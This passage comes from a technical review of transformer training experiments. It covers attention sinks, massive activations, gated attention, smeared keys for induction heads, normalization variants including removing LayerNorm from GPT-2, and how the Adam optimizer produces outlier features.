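| No gate (baseline) | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| The token's current vector | Channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| The token's current vector | Head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| The token's current vector | Token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
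| A learned constant | Channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| A learned constant | Head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| A learned constant | Layer | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| The token's position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only two gates bring the sink ratio far below the range produced by changing the recipe, and each has both properties. About 46 of the 1,024 heads still have a sink with one gate and about 66 with the other, although Sun, Canziani and colleagues write that these gates eliminate sinks. Extra parameters can't explain the drop, because one gate per head adds only about 4 million weights to a model with 6.5 billion.

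A single gate per token scales all heads in a layer together, so it can't turn one head off and leave another on. A gate set by position doesn't depend on the text, and one set by the token's embedding doesn't depend on the context. The single-number and embedding-based gates may have removed some sinks, but their sink ratios of about 31% are within the range that ordinary changes to the training recipe produce.

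The constant gates are useful as controls because they only rescale a weight matrix, so they can change how training proceeds but not what the model can compute. The same is true of the constant factor on the attention weights in the 60M runs. The models with constant gates have sink ratios within 5 points of the baseline's, but their largest activations are only about half as large. Even a halving of the largest activation is therefore weak evidence that a variant's new component does something useful.

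### Gates in larger experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested the same idea in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains 128 alternative MLPs and sends each token through eight of them. The models have 15 billion parameters, with 2.54 billion active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. In this table, attention to token 1 is averaged over heads and layers, and the largest activation is each layer's maximum, averaged over layers.

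| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to token 1 | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Per channel, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned constants | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Per channel, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

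Separate gates for each head nearly remove the sink, while shared and constant gates leave much of it. This order is much the same as in the 7B models, although the architecture, data and measure all differ.

The gate that never falls below 0.5 adds the most to the 7B evidence. It depends on the text and differs between heads, but it can't close:

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i W_g)$$

With this gate, attention to the first token is almost as high as with no gate, so adding a nonlinear step to the attention block is not enough to remove sinks. To remove them, the gate seems to need to be able to bring a head's output close to zero.

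The token that supplies a value also sets the gate on that value, so this gate can suppress a token's value for every later query but can't suppress a head's output for one particular query. Qiu and colleagues' figures show attention to the first token falling by about a third with this gate and the shared one, although they write that neither gate reduces it.

As with key biases, attention sinks can persist when activations are small. In the model with gated values, the first token still gets 29.7% of the attention, though the average largest activation is only 125.

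The improvement in perplexity has a separate explanation. Without a gate, a head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, which together amount to a single low-rank matrix. Qiu and colleagues argue that a gate between the two lets the head compute more complicated functions. Adding parameters elsewhere helped less. Sixteen more query heads added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.953, whereas the per-head gate added 1.6 million and lowered it to 5.792.

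They also attribute the gain from constant gates to this nonlinearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear. The fall from 6.026 to 5.917 in that run must come from a difference in training or from chance, so a gain of about 0.1 in the other runs may not reflect what the gate can compute.

In dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the MLPs to offset the parameters the gate added. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it, and the gated model had no attention sink. In deeper models trained on 1 trillion tokens, the baseline diverged at a peak learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model trained well and reached a slightly lower perplexity than it did at 0.0053.

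Qiu and colleagues then tested the 1.7B models on long texts. They trained both models further on sequences of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the baseline scored 79.5. When they stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the baseline scored 31.7. They suggest that the baseline did worse because its sinks adapt poorly to a changed position encoding, but they don't test this directly.

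These results are good evidence that an explicit gate can replace a sink, but they don't show that sinks only switch heads off. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Closing a gate also slows mixing, so both explanations predict fewer sinks in a gated model.

Adding gates to small heads could also help explain why they have few sinks. If heads of size 8 need to switch off but have too few dimensions to form a sink, they should learn to close their gates. If they have little need to switch off, the gates should stay open.

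### Induction heads and smeared keys

Changing a component can also test explanations of a model's abilities. Language models usually predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this in-context learning and measure it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They propose that most of it comes from induction heads.

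An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In "the cat sat near the", it attends to "cat", the word after the first "the", and makes "cat" more likely to come next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

The usual mechanism needs two layers, which *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes step by step:

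1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity in a modified form. The vector for "cat" now also records that "the" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer compares the current token, "the", with these records. Its query matches the key of "cat", so it attends to "cat" and copies it into the prediction.

In a one-layer model, the key for "cat" comes only from "cat" and its position, so a query for "the" can't find it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that one-layer models fail at this task unless they are very large, where size combines the number of heads, vector width and numerical precision.

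Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed, in models with more than one layer. Both changes could have had a common cause, so the researchers altered the keys to test the connection. In their "smeared key" models, each key also contains part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j' = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

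Each head learns its own $\alpha$. The key for "cat" contains some of the key for "the", while the value for "cat" still comes from "cat" alone. A single head can therefore use "the" to find "cat" and copy it without relying on an earlier layer.

If induction heads cause the abrupt improvement, smeared keys should let it happen in one-layer models and might make it happen sooner in deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models showed the improvement only with smeared keys, and that models with two or more layers showed it earlier with smeared keys than with ordinary ones.

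Giving a model an ability it lacked is often more convincing evidence than removing one, because bad training is unlikely to explain why a one-layer model gained the ability the theory predicted. But a smeared key also gives every head information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help in ways other than induction. Olsson and colleagues consider their overall evidence strong for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones.

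Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values:

$$k_j' = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1} \qquad v_j' = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

This change adds four learned numbers per head. In the paper's analysis, induction corresponds to taking the key entirely from the previous token and the value entirely from the current one, which is also what a fully smeared key does.

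They tested this on random sequences in which every repeated token was followed by the same token as before. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn the rule. A one-layer model with shifted keys and values learned it perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Extending the standard model to four layers did not make it learn faster.

Xu and colleagues also tested the change on a task where it should not help. The model had to memorize which token followed each of about 200 fixed pairs, and shifting made no clear difference. This suggests that the gain on the first task came from easier induction rather than faster learning in general.

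They then trained models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters, with and without the change, and report better performance or faster convergence with it. We can learn less about the mechanism from these larger runs than from the small ones, because easy access to the previous token could improve language modelling in several ways.

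## Runs that change normalization, and the origin of massive activations

Replacing the gated MLP with a plain one left the largest activation almost unchanged, so the 7B models must share some other feature that lets extreme values form. Normalization is a likely candidate because both its placement and its operation could contribute. In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual stream between blocks, so an extreme value stays there until a later block cancels it. RMSNorm also turns a vector with an extreme value into a sparse, nearly constant one, and queries can easily attend to the constant key that results.

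Pre-norm also allows large values in the residual stream, because each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream. Doubling a token's vector therefore leaves the next block's input unchanged. McClendon and colleagues describe the size of the residual stream as having almost no effect on the forward computation, although it does affect the gradients during training.

### Post-norm at 60M parameters

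Gu and colleagues trained a post-norm variant of their small model, which normalizes the residual stream after every block. Its sink ratio was 13.54%, or about 11 of the 80 heads, compared with 14 or 15 in the pre-norm baseline. Sinks therefore don't require pre-norm. The drop doesn't show that post-norm weakens them, because changes to the training recipe alone moved the ratio much further.

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's vector was unusually long before the normalization that ends each layer but not after it. The ordinary length afterward is almost guaranteed, because normalization gives every token's vector the same length, apart from the effect of the learned scale. With 768 channels, no entry of the normalized vector can exceed 27.7 before that scale is applied.

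Extreme values can still affect attention in the post-norm model, because normalizing them produces a sparse vector that the next attention block receives directly. The post-norm run moves the extreme values to a different place in the computation without removing them, so it can't test whether sinks depend on them.

Post-norm makes an extreme value harder to preserve than pre-norm, where a value of 2,000 stays near 2,000 without later blocks renewing it. Suppose one channel of a post-norm model accounts for all of a token's squared length, and each block adds an unrelated vector as long as the stream itself. The channel's share falls to a half after one normalization, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, so later blocks would have to keep renewing it.

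### Normalizing the output of each block

The 7B runs provide a better test, because some of their variants have much smaller activations throughout the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the pre-norm baseline with three other designs:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
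| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization reduces the largest activation by a factor of seven but eliminates only about 13 of the 471 sink heads. It also gives the lowest perplexity of any 7B run trained on 100 billion tokens. In all three variants, the largest activation is far below 1,447, the lowest value in any run that changed the optimizer settings or the number of training tokens. Their sink ratios, however, are within the range of those runs.

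The effect of sandwich normalization on the stream follows from the limit on a normalized vector:

1. After RMSNorm, no entry of a block's output can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in these models.
2. The learned scale $\gamma$ multiplies each channel, so block $j$ can change channel $c$ by at most $64\,|\gamma_{j,c}|$.
3. The stream is the sum of these changes, which limits its size after $i$ blocks:

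$$|h_{i+1,c}| \le |h_{1,c}| + 64\sum_{j=1}^{i}|\gamma_{j,c}|$$

With 64 blocks and every scale equal to 1, this limit still allows a channel to grow by 4,096, which is more than the baseline's largest activation. But it prevents the sudden jump seen in Llama models, where one early MLP writes a value in the thousands. With scales of 1, at least nine blocks would have to write the largest possible value to the same channel to raise it from a small starting value to 520. A larger scale would require fewer blocks, but it would also amplify the channel at every other token.

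Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, give a similar argument for typical growth. If each normalized output has variance $\beta_0$ and is unrelated to the stream, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_{i+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(h_i) + \beta_0$$

and the variance grows linearly with depth. If all the outputs pointed the same way, the entries themselves would grow linearly and the variance quadratically. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a bound with this quadratic growth for sandwich models, and finds no such limit for pre-norm ones.

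Kim and colleagues also trained models of each design. In a 1.5B pre-norm model, the variance of the residual stream grew roughly linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially later in training. A pre-norm block's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so the variance can grow exponentially only if training gives later blocks larger outputs. But variance doesn't distinguish a few massive activations from general growth, so these runs support the explanation of the 7B result but don't replicate the result itself.

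Their comparison of prediction quality is more careful than the one at 7B because it uses several learning rates and five seeds. At 400M parameters, the average loss was 3.43 with pre-norm and 3.34 with their version of sandwich normalization, which also normalizes the embeddings. At 1.5B, the losses were 3.29 and 3.18. So the small gain in perplexity at 7B is probably real. Post-norm had losses of 7.46 and 5.38, which are too high for us to learn anything useful from those runs about the internals of a working language model at these sizes.

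In the query-key variant, the largest activation falls from 520 to 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the extreme values serve mainly to influence queries and keys. But this variant still normalizes queries and keys, so an extreme value could still produce a nearly constant key. It no longer normalizes the input to the value matrix and the MLP, so an activation of 2,000 would reach both at full size. The first token's value vector, which must stay small for a sink to work, would then tend to become very large. This disruption is at least as good an explanation for the absence of extreme values.

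### Replacing normalization with a squashing function

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that treats every channel separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x_c) = \gamma_c \tanh(\alpha x_c) + \beta_c$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number shared by all channels in the layer, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a learned scale and shift. $\tanh$ is close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no learned scale or shift, (1, 1, 1, 9) becomes (0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 1.00). If the 9 were raised to 9,000, RMSNorm would shrink the other three entries almost to zero. With $\tanh$, the rounded outputs stay the same, so a single extreme value can't produce a sparse vector.

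The DynamicTanh model still adds each block's output to the residual stream without rescaling it, and its MLPs could still write very large values, since the squashed input can be as long as a normalized one. Yet its largest activation is only 153. Sandwich normalization prevents a single block from writing a huge value, while DynamicTanh stops such a value from turning into a sparse vector. Each change greatly reduces the activations, which suggests that values in the thousands depend on both steps being possible. But DynamicTanh also changes the gradients, so this run can't establish that models develop massive activations because they yield a sparse vector.

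Owen and colleagues found the same effect in a 1B Llama model, where DynamicTanh clearly reduced the largest activations. Key and value biases had not reduced them in their 1B model, so changing the normalization seems more reliable there. They argue that the result challenges the idea that normalization gives tokens with massive activations their distinctive keys and values, but it seems compatible with that idea, since a model without normalization would have little reason to produce massive activations. The result does challenge any claim that a token needs normalization to become distinctive.

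The sink ratio of 61.0% shows that sinks can form in some other way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the first token still serves as a stable reference point, but they don't identify the mechanism. The first token may have moderately large values in many channels. With $\alpha = 0.5$, any value above about 5 comes out close to 1, so a fixed pattern of such values would give every later block nearly the same input. Measuring how similar the first token's squashed vectors are across texts would test this.

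### Whether sinks and massive activations are independent

These runs establish fairly well that the size of massive activations depends on the design of the normalization, and that sinks can exist without massive activations. In one model, 42% of heads have a sink even though the largest activation is 92. The models with key biases had already shown that sinks can exist without massive activations, but they had a learned key in every head, which the normalization variants lack. McClendon and colleagues report that when Chen and colleagues (2026) weakened the gradients that flow through the values, massive activations shrank and the sinks persisted.

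Sun, Canziani and colleagues go further and describe massive activations as causally independent of sinks. All four combinations do occur in their 7B models:

| | Largest activation in the thousands or more | Largest activation of about 200 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio above 40% | Pre-norm baseline (46.0%; 3,818) | DynamicTanh (61.0%; 153) |
| Sink ratio below 15% | Loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 only (13.0%; 38,470) | Gate per channel (4.5%; 202) |

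If all four measurements are sound, neither phenomenon is necessary or sufficient for the other. The measurement in the lower left cell is the weakest, because that model may have sinks beyond the 64 positions measured.

Sinks and massive activations are not independent, because changes aimed at sinks can also reduce massive activations. The gates reduce the largest activation to about 200, even though they change neither the MLPs nor the normalization. The unnormalized sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues also lose both sinks and massive activations.

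Head size gives similar evidence. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced it from 128 to 8 at equal total width, the sink ratio fell and the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 1,205. With 32 heads per layer, the largest activation fell to 291, although that model is also smaller and predicts text less well. The MLPs in these models could still write extreme values to the residual stream. The simplest explanation is that a pre-norm model learns massive activations largely because they help it form sinks, and produces smaller ones when sinks are less useful.

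Sun, Canziani and colleagues rely on a similar dependence when they explain the gates, which they describe as "eliminating the structural need to maintain a spike token". The dependence seems to run mainly one way. Removing the need for sinks tends to remove massive activations too, but removing massive activations doesn't stop the model from forming sinks by other means. The late-position runs don't fit this explanation well unless those models have sinks that the study didn't measure.

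### Removing LayerNorm from a trained GPT-2

Researchers have also removed normalization from a model that already had it, mainly to make the model easier to interpret. The standard deviation $\sigma$ in LayerNorm depends on the outputs of all earlier blocks, so the effect of any one component on the model's output depends on all the others.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant $\bar\sigma$, the average over a sample of text:

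$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

The remaining step is linear (with a constant added), and researchers can merge it into the neighbouring weight matrices. Replacing all the norms at once broke the smallest GPT-2, and further training could not repair it. Heimersheim therefore replaced the norms one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. He began with the norms before the MLPs, then replaced those for queries and keys, those for values, and finally the one before the prediction.

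The first token's standard deviation is much larger than that of other tokens, so Heimersheim gave it a separate constant. He did the same for end-of-text tokens, and removed these exceptions only near the end of the procedure. It used about 500 million tokens in total and took about two hours on one GPU.

| Smallest GPT-2 | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
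| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

OpenWebText is the text used for fine-tuning, and HellaSwag is a sentence-completion test. The model without LayerNorm predicts OpenWebText better than the original does, but only because it was trained more on such text. Its loss is 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the fine-tuned control's. Heimersheim estimates that training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million would raise the loss by 0.05.

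Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. To keep the larger models stable, they added a penalty on differences between the tokens' standard deviations just before the final normalization. The losses below were measured on a version of the Pile that leaves out sequences containing tokens that don't appear in OpenWebText.

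| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without | Cost against fine-tuned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | 0.0645 |
| Medium | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | 0.0628 |
| Large | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | 0.0085 |
| XL | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | 0.0171 |

The increase in loss is small at every size, and longer fine-tuning didn't remove it. But on the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with about 2.5 for the control. The median stayed near 1, so a tiny fraction of the text caused nearly all of the increase. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences, probably because nothing rescales an unusually large vector before the model uses it to make a prediction.

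### First-token norms, sinks and interpretability

In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads with a sink fell much less, from 55.3% to 45.3%, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Baroni and colleagues report no sink rate for the fine-tuned control, so part of this fall could come from fine-tuning itself.

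The first-token vector is probably shorter because every token is now divided by the same constant. A vector seven times as long as the others is still seven times as long when it enters each block, so the later weights work badly unless it shrinks. The added penalty also favors a shorter vector, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. As in the 7B runs, the extreme vectors disappear while most of the sinks remain.

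For interpretability, the clearest gain is in direct logit attribution. This method estimates how much a component adds to the score of each possible next token, treating the final $\sigma$ as fixed. The exact answer comes from subtracting the component's output and recomputing the scores. In the smallest GPT-2, the estimate for attention heads was wrong by 49% of the average effect, and by 58% in the fine-tuned control. In the model without LayerNorm the error was zero, as it has to be. Let $r$ be the final vector, $c$ the component's output and $W_U$ the matrix that produces the scores, with the learned scale merged into it. Ignoring the centring step, which is linear anyway, the exact effect is

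$$\frac{r\,W_U}{\bar\sigma} - \frac{(r-c)\,W_U}{\bar\sigma} = \frac{c\,W_U}{\bar\sigma}$$

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an internal activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but the errors were about as large without LayerNorm, so other nonlinear parts of the model must cause most of them.

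Removal also disabled a known mechanism. GPT-2 has confidence neurons in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all the token scores about equally. They work by changing $\sigma$, and so how sharply the model distinguishes between tokens. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages raised the loss of the original medium-sized model but had no effect on the one without LayerNorm. That model is also more overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.034, compared with about 0.019 in the original. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval.)

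### The special role of the final normalization

Some of this overconfidence may come from removing the last norm. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) shows that this norm has a separate function, which is to keep the length of the final vector from affecting the prediction. Without it, doubling the vector's length doubles all the token scores. If there are two possible tokens with scores of 2 and 0, doubling the scores raises the first token's probability from 88% to 98%. Once the right token has the highest score, training can therefore reduce the loss just by making vectors longer.

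Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalization during pre-training, which is a case between a matched run and a repair of a finished model. Each norm starts as RMSNorm and gradually becomes a fixed rescaling:

$$g\,\frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\odot\gamma + (1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the token's vector, $c$ is a constant set when the change begins, and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are learned scales. The number $g$ stays at 1 during learning rate warmup, then falls smoothly to 0.

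They trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories, using six seeds for each design. Removing the norms inside the blocks raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final norm as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8% when an extra penalty kept the final vectors near a fixed length. Without the penalty, the token scores grew rapidly. The final norm controls the size of the scores, while the norms inside the blocks control what attention and the MLPs receive, so treating all normalization as one category can be misleading.

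### Removal after training and training without

The GPT-2 experiments show that a trained model can adapt to the loss of LayerNorm and still predict text nearly as well. They are poor evidence on whether sinks or massive activations would develop in a model trained without normalization from the start, because a fine-tuned model starts with sinks already in place. The medium-sized GPT-2 had only 500 steps of fine-tuning, so many of its sink heads may be left over from the original model.

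The small increase in loss doesn't show that normalization is unnecessary during training either. Heimersheim expects leading models to keep using it in training, and Baroni and colleagues expect training with no normalization at all to work only for small models. Nabeshima, for example, trained a four-layer model without normalization in 2024.

Heimersheim proposes that interpretability researchers study the model without LayerNorm in place of the original, but says it is unknown whether findings about one would hold for the other. Findings about sinks in particular may not, because the original relies on extreme values at the first token and the altered model no longer has them. The 7B DynamicTanh model is better evidence that sinks can form without normalization. It has a nonlinear function in place of the norms, but it was trained from random weights, so its sinks can't be left over from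 a model that had normalization.

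## Runs that test what causes outlier features

Normalization affects how large activations grow. Outliers also sit in only a few channels, which is odd because nothing in the transformer's formula obviously favours one channel over another. Researchers have suspected both normalization and the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, and have trained models with one or both changed.

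### Why large values in single channels are a puzzle

Attention and MLP blocks read the residual stream through some weight matrices and write to it through others. Rotating the stream and all of these matrices together leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In two dimensions, suppose a token vector is (10, 0), with an outlier in channel 1, and the weight vector that reads it is (1, 2). Their dot product is 10. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (7.07, 7.07) and (−0.71, 2.12), which removes the outlier but leaves the dot product at 10.

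*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies such rotations to trained models to make them easier to quantize. Quantizing a rotated Llama 2 70B to 4 bits raised its perplexity by at most 0.47.

If training were equally likely to produce any of these equivalent models, each feature would point in a random direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ channels. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests this by measuring the kurtosis of each token's vector, with the mean subtracted. The entries of a random direction behave like samples from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of such directions, so the kurtosis should be about 3. A higher value shows that the model has a privileged basis, meaning its individual channels have special significance, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that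 it lacks one.

The activations of the 200M-parameter model had a kurtosis far above 3. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 channels had values above 6. After a random rotation, the same activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

Two parts of ordinary training do treat channels separately. LayerNorm has a separate learned scale, or gain, for each channel. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, rescales the step for each weight:

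$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about $\eta$ regardless of its gradient's size.

If the gradient for two weights is (4, 1), plain gradient descent steps along (4, 1) and Adam along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, compute the step and rotate the step back, gradient descent still gives (4, 1), but Adam gives (1.41, 0). Adam's path through training therefore depends on the choice of axes, which could explain why features line up with them.

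### Eliminating LayerNorm and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues first tested LayerNorm. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all channels, so it works the same way however the coordinates are rotated. The model performed as well as before, and the kurtosis of its activations was similar or higher. A model trained with Adam can therefore develop outliers without LayerNorm's separate treatment of channels.

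Rounding errors were another possible cause. Adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own channels. Elhage and colleagues found that rotating a trained model changed its loss far less than training with a different random seed does.

Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both learned as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

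In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks' weights use. With independent rotations, only small traces remained there. Outliers therefore seem to line up with the axes of the weights and to depend on many layers sharing them. Adam rescales its steps along these axes. Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the likely cause, but only provisionally, because they hadn't changed the optimizer.

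In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12M-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD with momentum (gradient descent with a running average of the gradient). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

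This is good evidence that Adam matters in Caples and Neuhaus's model, though they go further and call it conclusive. SGD has none of Adam's rescaling, so comparing the two can't show whether the rescaling itself matters or only the axes along which Adam rescales.

### Adam in rotated coordinates

OrthoAdam, an optimizer from Kaul and colleagues, keeps the rescaling and changes the axes. It uses a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which stays fixed during training:

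1. Rotate the gradient $g$ to get $\bar g = Qg$.
2. Update the running averages of $\bar g$ and its square.
3. Compute Adam's step from these averages.
4. Rotate the step back with $Q^\top$ and apply it to the weights.

These runs compare optimizers in GPT-2 models with 130M parameters. All the models below use softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, and an RMSNorm with a single gain shared by all channels. The SGD models were trained for eight times as long as the others.

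| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

RMSProp divides by $\sqrt{v}$ as Adam does, but doesn't average the gradient. The OrthoAdam run is the best evidence that the axes matter, because it kept the rescaling but had no outliers, at nearly the same perplexity. The run with SGD and momentum shows that a model can predict text well without outliers, though it took far more training.

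Combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 also worked at 1.4 billion parameters. Kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 at other tokens, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

McClendon and colleagues measured how Adam can keep a channel large. In the 410M Pythia model, the raw gradient pushed the weights behind the large channels outward at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeded the decay. Adam magnifies a small but steady gradient because it divides by $\sqrt{v}$, which is small when the gradient is small. This explains how a group of large channels can persist, but not why some channels in the group later shrink while others stay large.

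### A block without normalization

He and colleagues started with normalization instead. Outliers formed in their models whether the norm was LayerNorm, RMSNorm or one with no learned parameters, and they also formed with post-norm. All of these models still normalize their activations, so to test normalization itself, He and colleagues had to remove it without ruining training. They designed the Outlier Protected block to do this.

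This block scales down the output of each attention or MLP sublayer before adding it to the stream, giving $h + \beta F(h)$, with $\beta$ proportional to one over the square root of the depth. Without normalization, a sublayer's output grows with its input. If the output has the same variance as the stream and is uncorrelated with it, each addition multiplies the variance by $1+\beta^2$. Over 64 sublayers, the variance would grow by a factor of $2^{64}$ with $\beta = 1$, but only about 2.7 with $\beta = 1/8$.

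Normalization also limits attention scores. When scores grow too large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, which makes training unstable. The Outlier Protected block limits the scores with QK normalization. When He and colleagues left out any such limit, training became unstable. The block can also scale the inputs to the MLP's nonlinear function by a constant to keep them at a suitable size.

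The new block matched pre-norm in perplexity, with 18.9 against 19.1 at 100M parameters and ties at 320M (16.2) and 1.2B (13.9). At 1.2B, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in an early layer of the pre-norm model but reached at most about 20 with the new block. At 7B, after 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis rose above 600 with pre-norm and stayed below 10 with the new block, and the losses again matched.

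He et al. describe the kurtosis gap at 1.2B parameters as up to four orders of magnitude. By their formula, kurtosis lies between 1 and the number of channels, so a ratio of 10,000 would require at least 10,000 channels. A single layer that wide would have about 1.2 billion weights, as many as the whole model. The claim may refer to kurtosis minus 1.

The models compared also differ in more than normalization. He et al. show that scaling down the blocks' outputs reduces outliers even in pre-norm models, so part of the reduction here may come from $\beta$. A pre-norm model with the same $\beta$ and QK normalization would be a closer match.

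They describe the question of why normalization causes outliers as "still unanswered", but they offer a partial explanation. Let $X$ be the activations of $n$ tokens in $d$ channels, scaled so that their mean square is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b}(XX^\top)_{ab}^2$$

The right side grows when the tokens' vectors become more alike, so the left side must grow too, through either kurtosis or correlations between channels. In the 1.2B pre-norm model, the layer with a kurtosis above 1,000 also had an average similarity between tokens above 0.8, and kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together.

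Similarity alone can't produce outliers, however. Two identical tokens have a kurtosis of 2, the maximum for two channels, if both are $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, but a kurtosis of 1, the minimum, if both are $(1, 1)$. One pair is a rotation of the other, so something that depends on the axes must determine which one arises. Adam could do this because it rescales each weight separately, and He and colleagues find that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer does so.

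### Crossing normalization with the optimizer

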